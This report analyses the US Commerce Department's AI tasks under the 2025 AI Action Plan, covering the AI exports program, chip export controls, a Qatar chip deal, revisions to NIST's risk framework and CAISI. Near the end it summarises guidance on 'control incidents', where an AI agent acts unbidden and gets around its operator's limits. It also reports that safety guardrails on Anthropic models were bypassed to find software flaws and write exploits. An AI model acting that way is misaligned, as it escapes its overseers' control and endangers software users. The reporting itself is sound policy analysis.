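# Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, the 2025 AI Action Plan and American AI exports

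## What the 2025 plan asked of the Commerce Department

The US Department of Commerce helps American companies sell abroad, develops technical standards, and decides which sensitive American goods need government permission to be exported. On July 23, 2025, the White House gave the department a large share of the federal government's work on artificial intelligence. It did so through a policy paper, America's AI Action Plan, and Executive Order 14320, which directed Commerce to set up a program promoting American AI exports.

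Howard Lutnick has run the department since February 2025. The Senate confirmed him on February 18 by 51 votes to 45. He had previously led the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald for more than thirty years and co-chaired Donald Trump's 2024 transition team. He was still in office in early December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

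Four parts of Commerce matter here. The International Trade Administration (ITA) promotes exports and has commercial officers around the world. For AI, it also planned a website, AIexports.gov, to connect American companies with foreign buyers, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and standards, which companies mostly follow by choice. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, has a smaller role.

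### The Action Plan and how far it binds

Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, and gave his staff 180 days to write it. Three officials signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Lutnick did not sign it. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP. Ball has said that comments from federal agencies sharpened the text, so Commerce probably had some influence on what the plan asked it to do.

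The plan's premise is that the United States is in an AI race, and the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Its recommendations fall under three "pillars". The first covers innovation at home, through less regulation, more research and faster adoption. The second covers physical infrastructure such as data centers, chip factories and the power grid. The third covers diplomacy and security, which includes getting allies to use American AI, keeping advanced technology from adversaries, and testing powerful models for national security risks.

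The White House (2025) said in a press release that the plan included over 90 policy actions. Commerce or one of its bureaus appears in about 45 of the recommendations in *2025 AI Action Plan*, a plain-text copy from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, though in many of these Commerce only assists another department.

None of these proposals is law. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe their aim as articulating "policy recommendations". *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states more bluntly that they are only proposals and go no further than the tools federal agencies have. Lutnick would break no rule by ignoring one. The risk of displeasing the president is a real constraint on a cabinet secretary, but nobody outside the White House could hold him to a proposal.

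An executive order is more binding than the plan. It can have the force of law if the president issues it under a power he has, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The plan sets no date for its recommendation to "establish and operationalize" an export program. Under Section 3(a) of the export order (Federal Register, 2025), the Secretary of Commerce "shall" establish the program within 90 days, which made the deadline October 21, 2025.

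Even the executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), binds only officials. It does not require companies to export anything or foreign governments to buy. Its legal basis is the president's general authority and a statute on delegating presidential functions.

Commerce can issue binding rules even though the plan only makes recommendations. BIS has had the power to restrict exports under the Export Control Reform Act since 2018, and its new rules bind companies whether or not a plan recommended them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), by contrast, is voluntary guidance, so NIST could carry out the plan's recommendation on it in full without requiring any company to change a product.

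The expected pace is also vague. In its press release, the White House promised action "in the coming weeks and months". Ball's essay *America's AI Action Plan*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day the plan came out, described steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. A task still unfinished in early December 2026, a little over sixteen months after the plan's publication, was late by the press release's timeline but still within the period Ball described.

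On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already covers under "artificial intelligence". That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals that people set, not only machines cleverer than people. Some agencies still use both terms on the same web page. The order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, according to the lawyer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, and it didn't change any of Commerce's tasks. In a Commerce document from late 2026, "SI" refers to the same technology that the 2025 plan called AI.

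### Chips, licenses and diversion

Much of the assignment concerns advanced AI chips, processors that do the enormous numbers of simple parallel calculations needed to train and run large AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

"Advanced" has a technical meaning in export rules. In October 2023 BIS set a threshold based on a score:

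score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. BIS controlled exports of data center chips that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. BIS added a second test based on performance relative to the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise have wired together many smaller chips that each scored below the limit.

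An export control requires government permission before a given item goes to a given place, buyer or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants this permission by issuing an export license. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. The same chip can therefore ship freely to one country, need a license for a second, and have almost no chance of approval for a third. Some American controls also apply to goods made abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, BIS can restrict items that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, including chips that never enter the United States.

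The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organizations rather than whole countries. BIS adds an organization after finding that it poses a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers then need a license to send it controlled American goods. For example, BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019.

Diversion occurs when controlled goods reach a buyer, or are put to a use, that the license or the rules do not allow. Suppose a firm in a friendly country lawfully buys a few hundred servers, says they are for a local data center, and ships them on to a company in China. To detect this, someone has to check later where the servers are, which BIS calls end-use monitoring. These checks require people on the ground, and they are difficult because chips are easy to move.

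### The tasks

Commerce's main tasks under the plan fall into export promotion, standards and testing, and export controls. The last column of the table lists what an outsider could check to see whether Commerce had finished each task. The White House set no such test for most tasks, so for those the column gives the most natural one.

| Task | Who does it | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
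| **Export promotion** | | |
| Set up a program that gathers proposals for full-stack packages | Commerce; ITA runs the program | A working program and a list of chosen proposals |
| Argue in international bodies for AI rules that favor innovation and counter authoritarian influence | Commerce and the State Department | No clear test |
| **Standards and testing** | | |
| Remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF | NIST | A revised text |
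| Test leading Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | CAISI | Published evaluations, but only "as appropriate" |
| Test leading models for cyberattack and weapons risks, with their developers | CAISI | No clear test |
| Assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other security flaws | CAISI | No clear test |
| Write guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI systems | NIST and CAISI | Published guidelines |
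| Hold meetings on how to build AI evaluations | CAISI | At least two meetings a year |
| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centers | NIST and CAISI, with defense and intelligence agencies | Published standards |
| **Export controls** | | |
| Explore features that verify which country an advanced chip is in | Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council | No clear test |
| Work with intelligence officials against chip diversion, and expand end-use monitoring | Commerce | More checks than before, but with no target |
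| Write new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Commerce; BIS writes such rules | A published rule |
| Persuade allies to adopt American controls | Commerce and the Defense Department | Matching rules abroad |

A full-stack package bundles everything a foreign buyer would need, from chips and data systems to models, security measures and applications. Consortia of companies propose the packages. Commerce selects among them, and then the State Department and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank help close the deals.

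The item on chipmaking machines addresses a gap in existing export controls. The United States and its allies restrict the major systems that a chip factory needs but leave many of the components inside them uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker that can't buy a finished machine may still be able to buy the parts for one.

The plan also gives Commerce AI work outside these three groups. NTIA is to bring people together to discuss small businesses' use of open models (models anyone can download and modify) and supply chains for robots and drones. The department's chip subsidy office is to drop conditions unrelated to making chips. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are to study how AI affects jobs.

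The plan sets no dates for Commerce's tasks. The only number attached to any of them is CAISI's two meetings a year, which is probably about the least important item on the list. The export program has a deadline only because the export order set one. Several tasks would produce a document, so someone can at least check whether it exists. The rest are worded so loosely that Commerce could fulfill them by doing very little. It could "explore" location verification in a single meeting, and NIST need only "consider" turning its deepfake testing program into a formal guideline. One recommendation, to build and maintain national security tests for AI, appears in identical words under both frontier models and biosecurity, which suggests that nobody designed the list for tracking progress.

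The revision of the AI RMF looks like the easiest task to verify, since anyone can search the text for the terms NIST was asked to remove. CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention one of them, misinformation, so NIST had nothing to delete on that point.

The National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* similarly complained that even the plan's promising ideas needed more concrete recommendations. The criticism is fair, at least for end-use monitoring, where a target for the number of checks would have been simple to include. The usual defense, that a government-wide plan sets direction and leaves agencies to work out the schedule, applies better to work such as persuading allies to copy American rules, because nobody could know in July 2025 when an ally would agree.

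### One department, two jobs

Commerce has to promote exports of American AI and also block some of them. In principle, the two jobs are compatible, because they apply to different countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls* describes more exports to allies and partners and stricter controls on adversaries. Every consortium's proposal must also comply with the export control rules, according to the law firm. The White House treats the two jobs as one strategy. It argues that if America does not meet foreign demand, other countries will buy from its rivals and come to depend on them, so selling to allies and partners also helps contain China.

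The plan offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", but some willing countries may lack the ability or much desire to police what happens to every server inside their borders. Each large sale creates another place from which chips can be diverted, and BIS has to watch it on what CSET calls a notoriously slim budget. CSET suggests that help from the intelligence agencies could make up some of the shortfall without a vote in Congress. But if tighter checks mean that a buyer has to wait months for a license and then submit to inspections, a Chinese supplier with fewer requirements starts to look attractive, which is what the export program is meant to prevent.

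Export sales are also more visible than export enforcement. A sale brings an announcement, a dollar figure and a grateful company. When BIS prevents a diversion, the public sees nothing, and when it fails to prevent one, the public may not find out for a year or more. A department under pressure to show results therefore has an obvious reason to favor sales. This doesn't prove that Lutnick's department did so, and putting both jobs under one person has the advantage that he can settle conflicts between them. But a long list of deals would be poor evidence that the department was doing both jobs well.

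By late 2026, members of Congress were pressing Lutnick on enforcement of the export controls. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to him that America could not keep its lead in AI if the agency protecting that lead failed to enforce its own controls, according to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026) reported that senators would question him at the December 17 hearing about how Nvidia's technology got to China despite the controls.

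An assessment of the export program, the risk framework or the chip controls has to establish what the White House ordered or recommended, what Commerce delivered, and what effect can be shown. Commerce's part might be a rule, a program or a published test. The effect is much the hardest to show because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Foreign governments were buying American chips and models before July 2025, and Nvidia might have made a sale that Commerce announces under its program even without the program.

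## How companies get an AI export package approved and what they gain

The export order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires a full-stack package to cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The hardware layer includes chips, storage, networking and cloud services. Companies must also name the countries or regions they want to sell to, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help they want.

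Lutnick picks the packages after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of OSTP. (Commerce's 2026 documents use the newer title "Secretary of War" for the Secretary of Defense.) He has less say over financing, which the Secretary of State coordinates as chair of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body whose members are to use whatever tools existing law gives them. The Export-Import Bank can make and guarantee loans. The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation can buy stakes in projects and insure them against political risks, such as a foreign government seizing a data center. The U.S. Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. The order created no new fund, though the Export-Import Bank launched an initiative called ExportAI on May 21, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

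### From the order to the first 33 packages

On October 28, 2025, a week after the order's deadline, ITA said in a Federal Register request for comments that it had established the program. The order had required Commerce to "establish and implement" the program, but companies still had no way to apply.

The request contained 28 questions, including which countries should come first, when foreign companies should be allowed to join, and whether to choose many consortia or few. Commerce evidently hadn't settled these basic questions about what the program was for three months after the order. ITA later moved the deadline for comments from November 28 to December 13, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). ITA received 238 comments.

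On March 16, 2026, Commerce announced that it would take proposals from April 1. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that delays and occasional confusion had already affected the rollout. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), described two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers to foreign buyers in general. An on-demand consortium is formed for one deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs. Commerce published the detailed rules in the Federal Register on April 10, nine days after applications opened, and they covered only pre-set consortia. Companies forming a consortium for a single deal had to wait until November 30 to apply.

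Proposals went first to a new Commerce office, the National AI Center, since renamed the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration (ITA)'s *National SI Center* (2026), a web page last updated in October, describes the department as "establishing" the center as the main national gateway for AI exports. If the page was current, ITA was still setting up the office six months after assigning it to receive applications.

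Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS's report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials in the same report warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy work.

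Commerce had said it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and then decide within 60 calendar days. On that schedule, a complete proposal that arrived on the last day would have received a decision by about September 19. Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, eight weeks later and almost sixteen months after the order. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since the 60 days began only when a proposal was complete. The unexpected number of applications and the shortage of staff probably explain much of the rest.

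The 33 packages are 42 percent of the applications. Commerce didn't necessarily reject the other 45. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the 33 as a first group, and the rules allow unsuccessful applicants to revise and resubmit their proposals.

### The tests a proposal has to meet

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. A consortium needs no particular legal form or number of members, but one company must serve as its "anchor member", file the proposal and deal with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign parent and experience of selling abroad. In every layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium.

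Foreign companies can join too, within limits that differ by layer. The strictest limits apply to "countries of concern", a legal category. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* gives China and Russia as examples.

| Layer | Limits on foreign suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware | American content should make up at least 51 percent of the total value |
| Data, security and applications | No company based in a country of concern, or in which such a country or its nationals hold a controlling majority |
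| Models | The model's owner has to be at least 51 percent American, and a country of concern may not control it even through a minority stake |

Two exceptions loosen these limits. For an open model, an American company can satisfy the ownership rule by handling deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A French open model could qualify this way, but a Chinese one could not. Commerce can also approve a foreign company as a "National Champion Enterprise", which may supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

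The rules on Chinese hardware are less clear. The call bars members, subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern, yet it requires consortia to disclose any hardware that companies from those countries provide. Presumably the disclosure rule covers parts further down the supply chain, though the text doesn't say so.

The 51 percent test applies to the hardware layer as a whole. For the definition of American content, the call refers to existing guidance from Commerce's export promotion service. OIT's *STEP U.S. Content Definition/Formula* (2019), written for a federal program that helps small exporters, gives that service's formula for goods:

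American content = ex-factory price − value contributed by foreign sources

The ex-factory price is a product's price as it leaves the factory, before shipping. Suppose a consortium offers a foreign government the following hardware (all figures are invented).

| Item | Ex-factory price ($ million) | Foreign value ($ million) | American content ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers, including chips | 600 | 360 | 240 |
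| Networking equipment | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Storage | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooling systems | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **490** | **510** |

American content is 510 ÷ 1,000, or 51 percent, so the package passes. The servers alone would reach only 40 percent. The cooling systems make up the difference, and they count because the program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, lists them under hardware. If the buyer already had a cooled building and wanted only the other three items, American content would fall to 350 ÷ 800, or about 44 percent, even though the chips would be the same.

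The treatment of chip design could matter even more. Suppose an American firm designs a chip, pays a Taiwanese factory and other foreign suppliers $6,000 to make it, and sells it for $30,000 (again, invented figures). Under the subtraction formula, $24,000 of the price, or 80 percent, counts as American. But the call also describes American content as value "originating from U.S.-based manufacturing", and on a strict reading the designer's profit wouldn't count. The first reading makes it easy for sellers of expensive American-designed chips to reach 51 percent, while the second could make it very hard.

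A proposal that meets the threshold gets only a presumption in its favor on that one point, and Commerce can still approve a proposal that falls short.

The anchor has to describe how the consortium will protect data and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards those protections follow. The proposal also has to identify products, destinations and uses that could raise export control problems, and describe how the companies will comply with the rules. Applicants don't have to know who the final users will be, which is reasonable for a package without a buyer. But this means Commerce approves packages before anyone knows who will end up with the chips, which is the most important question about diversion.

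Finally, officials judge whether the package serves the national interest. They consider its compliance with the rules, its contribution to the export order's goals, its national security risks and its cybersecurity. They use no fixed scoring formula, and the weight of each factor can change from one proposal or market to the next. CyberScoop observed that this leaves federal decision-makers wide latitude. Some latitude is sensible, because the same package might be harmless in one country and risky in another. But without scores, a rejected company can't easily tell why it was rejected, and outsiders can't easily tell whether political connections helped an approved one. The program has no cap on the number of packages, so Commerce never has to choose between two acceptable proposals.

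### What approved companies get

Designation, the formal name for approval, puts a package on what Commerce calls a menu, which American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. A designated consortium may also get:

- introductions to foreign officials and government advocacy for its bids
- priority when BIS reviews its export license applications
- referrals to federal lenders and insurers

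The call promises only "one or more" of these benefits, and only when officials judge that they serve American interests. It also rules out several guarantees. BIS can still refuse a license, and the Export-Import Bank and the other financing agencies apply their own standards and can turn a project down. Commerce can support a competitor, including one outside the program, and a foreign buyer can choose another supplier or buy nothing.

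A faster license review could still be worth a lot to a company whose customer is waiting for chips. Companies that sell mostly software may gain more from the introductions. The benefits seem unlikely to change much for a large firm that already has offices and government customers around the world.

Several of the chosen leaders are firms of that sort. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), Commerce's list names 19 anchor companies for the 33 consortia, so some lead more than one. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

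Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another. Its package runs on the company's own cloud, Hyperforce, with data tools from Informatica and models from Salesforce and other companies, Stan reported. The buyer would use these through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Since cloud services count toward the hardware layer, a package like this could apparently qualify without sending any chips abroad. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, which makes the company a good example of the problem critics raise.

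### Would the sales happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program may lack additionality, meaning that it could approve deals industry would pursue without it. They also criticize Commerce for giving companies little guidance on which markets mattered or how it would judge proposals, which left the main strategic decisions to whichever consortia applied.

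The call doesn't require companies to show that they need the government's help, though it partly addresses the question. Applicants have to identify their foreign competitors, and a proposal generally looks stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But Commerce can approve packages for any foreign market, and evidence of a buyer's interest is optional.

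Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that fixing this would be difficult. The deals that most need government support are also the most likely to fail commercially, and countries where China is a serious competitor often want to keep buying from both sides. They suggest concentrating on politically uncommitted countries, serious customers, and uses of AI that would be costly to switch away from later. When the government arranges a deal, they want the foreign partner to choose among competing American bids.

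Officials defend the program mainly on strategic grounds. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Lutnick argued that promoting complete American systems would strengthen the economy, national security and ties with allies. William Kimmitt, who heads ITA, added that it would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology and standards. These statements describe the program's goals and don't show that it will achieve them.

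The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a more concrete reason in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). It calls the program "ambitious and essential" and notes that Chinese companies already market "AI in a box", which bundles Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models for less technically sophisticated markets. A ministry with few engineers may well prefer one product to five separate contracts, and separate American companies might not assemble that product without encouragement. This is a good argument for packages aimed at such buyers, but a much weaker one for packages aimed at rich countries whose governments already know how to buy from Microsoft.

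As of early December 2026, no sale could yet be credited to the program. Commerce had named its first packages less than three weeks earlier, and the route for specific deals had been open for only a few days. Large government technology contracts usually take much longer.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits ITA's Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign governments for American bidders, with $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025. That is about five times the total for the same period of the Biden administration. But Commerce published the figure in October 2026, before it had designated any AI package, so none of the total came from one. The figure also doesn't separate contracts that American companies won because of the lobbying from those they would have won anyway.

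Comparing the consortia Commerce chose with those it didn't could eventually provide a rough test of whether the program increases foreign sales. If both groups sell about as much abroad, the program probably adds little. If the chosen consortia sell more, the result will be harder to interpret, because Commerce presumably picked the stronger proposals.

### The agreement with Qatar

On November 23, 2026, a week after naming the 33 packages, Commerce announced a much more definite deal, made directly with a foreign government. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), it agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run in Qatar. Commerce put the value at tens of billions of dollars.

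Under the agreement, Commerce has committed to authorizing exports of up to 300,000 chips to a known destination. A designated consortium gets no such commitment, only a place on a menu of export packages and a promise of priority. But the announcement doesn't show that anyone has ordered 300,000 chips.

Additionality looks different here too, because the chips couldn't lawfully go to Qatar without Commerce's authorization, which makes the department's decision necessary for the sales. But Commerce is taking credit for lifting the government's own restriction, and Qatar's demand for American chips didn't need much promotion.

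The agreement also does less to spread American AI than a full-stack package would. Commerce's announcement covers chips but mentions no American models or applications. American companies will presumably run many of their own products in the data centers they operate, but QAI could use its 100,000 chips to run Chinese models unless the terms forbid it.

Commerce says the agreement has rigorous security terms, similar to those in earlier deals with other countries in the region. The terms cover physical access to the chips, remote access to their computing power, and checks on customers' identities. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect four days before the announcement, also covers remote access. BIS has to monitor compliance with the agreement for as long as it runs, at QAI and at every American-run data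 center that receives the chips.

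## Rewriting the AI risk framework, and Lutnick's case against safety regulation

NIST published the AI RMF on January 26, 2023, after Congress told it to write one in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a trustworthy AI system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST then gives organizations a method for getting there, which it divides into four functions. A hospital that wanted an AI tool for reading X-rays might apply them like this:

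- **Govern:** put a named executive in charge of the tool's risks, train the staff, and write down who may overrule it.
- **Map:** work out where doctors will use the tool, on which patients, and who could be hurt if it is wrong.
- **Measure:** test how often it misses a fracture, and whether it misses more on some machines or some kinds of patient.
- **Manage:** decide whether to fix the tool, limit its use or withdraw it.

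Governing covers the whole organization, while the hospital could repeat the other three steps for each AI system. NIST could do nothing if the hospital skipped a step.

The framework matters mainly because others use it. On its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST offers a playbook of suggested actions and a "crosswalk" to other guidance. Compliance departments use the framework to organize their checks. A 2025 Texas AI law gives companies a possible defense if they catch a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's companion guidance on generative AI. The law refers to the most recent version of that guidance, so NIST's edits can have legal effects even though the guidance itself is not binding.

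### What the deletions would change

NIST is to remove misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework, which has less on these subjects than one might expect. The framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, and its executive summary covers risks to the environment and the planet without mentioning climate change.

DEI does appear by name under Govern 3, where NIST asks organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. Deleting it would remove a federal recommendation about who should take part when a company decides whether a system is too risky. Some companies would still put together mixed teams for practical reasons, since a group of engineers may not notice that a benefits chatbot confuses people who read English poorly. The neighboring items on written responsibilities,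 staff training and executives' responsibility for risk decisions wouldn't change.

The framework's passages on fairness are a harder case. Suppose a bank's fraud detector blocks 2 percent of honest customers in one ethnic group and 6 percent in another. An engineer can measure that gap without having an opinion on diversity programs. If NIST reads its instructions narrowly, it will delete Govern 3 and leave bias testing alone, but if it reads them broadly, it could treat bias testing as a form of DEI. It would then also have to find and remove passages like the playbook's suggestion to ask whether a system's outputs foster "public trust and equity".

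Even the broad version would not change the bank's legal duties. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, warns companies not to gut their bias testing, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act apply regardless of what NIST recommends. The loss of guidance would mostly affect uses of AI that no such law covers, where NIST's advice may be the only reason anyone tests for bias.

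Most of the material on carbon and false information is in a companion document, the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST cites an estimate in the profile that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. Without that passage, a company choosing between two models would have one less reason to ask the vendors about energy use, and it wouldn't normally see their electricity bills.

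The profile also warns that generative AI makes large disinformation and misinformation campaigns easier to run. If the warning were deleted, developers would have one less reason to check whether a model will, for example, write a thousand fake local news stories on request. They would still have reason to check whether it invents medical facts, because NIST's separate advice on validity and reliability would remain.

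NIST may not have to revise the profile. The Action Plan names only the framework, and NIST describes its task as revising "AI RMF (1.0)". On a literal reading, NIST could complete that task and keep nearly everything it has published about carbon and disinformation.

### Free speech and neutrality

The AI Action Plan defends the deletions mainly on free speech grounds. It calls for AI systems to be built with free expression in mind and for government policy not to interfere with that expression. It also calls for federal agencies to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas", according to the copy at AGORA.

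There is a serious argument for rewriting the framework. If a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, a company that hopes for federal contracts has a reason to make its model refuse contested but lawful claims, and someone has to decide which claims those are. Diversity programs are also politically contested, and a standards agency is most useful when people of all politics are willing to use its documents.

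The free-speech argument best supports deleting the framework's references to misinformation. It gives little reason to delete carbon emissions, which don't involve anyone's speech, and the plan offers no other reason. The argument would also go too far if NIST applied it to bias testing, because a fraud detector that blocks the wrong customers is worse at detecting fraud.

The procedure also weakens the claim to neutrality. NIST wrote the framework through public consultation, and the White House then chose subjects to remove. Removing a subject on political instructions isn't obviously more neutral than including it. The same section of the plan has CAISI test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, so the administration evidently thinks officials can recognize slanted information in some cases. A defender could fairly reply that exposing a foreign state's propaganda puts no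 pressure on Americans' lawful speech, but that distinction only helps defend removing the subject of misinformation, not the others.

NIST said in summer 2026 that it was revising the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a draft or final version of the disputed revision by early December. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The 2023 text, including Govern 3, therefore remained current.

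Deleting Govern 3 and a few phrases would take an afternoon, so the delay could mean that NIST is rewriting much more than the plan asked for, or that nobody there considers the job urgent. Its staff were working on related guidance, and in April 2026 they released a concept note for a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure.

### From safety institute to standards center

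Lutnick moved much faster on the institution that tests AI models. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023. On June 3, 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan, Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said the new center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while ensuring commercial AI met national security standards.

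Lutnick had outlined an alternative to regulation at his confirmation hearing that January, where he proposed NIST's voluntary cybersecurity standards as the model for AI. Organizations in other countries also use those standards, and he hoped American AI standards would spread the same way.

The center has since changed its name again to match the president's preferred term. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

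The Action Plan added to the center's work. Besides testing models for weapons risks, backdoors and Chinese censorship, the center is to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a program on how AI models work inside and how people can keep control of them. It is also to help organize a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems, and to share intelligence on advanced foreign projects. In March, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the center's focus areas were adoption at home, adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

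Despite everything on that list, the government kept working on AI safety. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, and it had renegotiated older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In October the center at NIST, together with the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around the limits its operator set. The agencies recommend that companies watch for such behavior, keep the evidence, shut the activity down, check their containment before restarting, and notify the government. This is AI safety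 in any ordinary sense, though all ten practices are voluntary.

### Dominance as a route to security

Together, Lutnick's statements and the center's mandate suggest an argument that begins with a premise from the Action Plan, that the leading country sets the world's standards. Regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones, so heavy regulation could make America lose that position. Voluntary testing finds the dangers that matter most for national security without the delay of writing rules. On this reasoning, American dominance is itself a safety policy.

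Leading in AI doesn't make a country's models safe. A new model that could help an amateur attack a power grid would be dangerous whether it was built in the United States or China, and the leading country will usually face such dangers first. Developers can also refuse a voluntary test, or take it and ignore the result, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

Lutnick's side has a decent reply. The big developers have mostly agreed to testing, and they depend on the government's goodwill. Detailed rules written in 2023 would probably have been obsolete by 2026. And if a company did release something dangerous, the government could still use powers it already had. But that last point is a big concession, because it means the voluntary system relies on compulsion in the most dangerous cases, and Lutnick had to use those powers in June 2026.

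### The restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting out a voluntary process for new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026).

The American company Anthropic released two powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, at around the same time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes public reports that another American company told senior officials researchers had found a way past the safety guardrails. With this method, someone could use a model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

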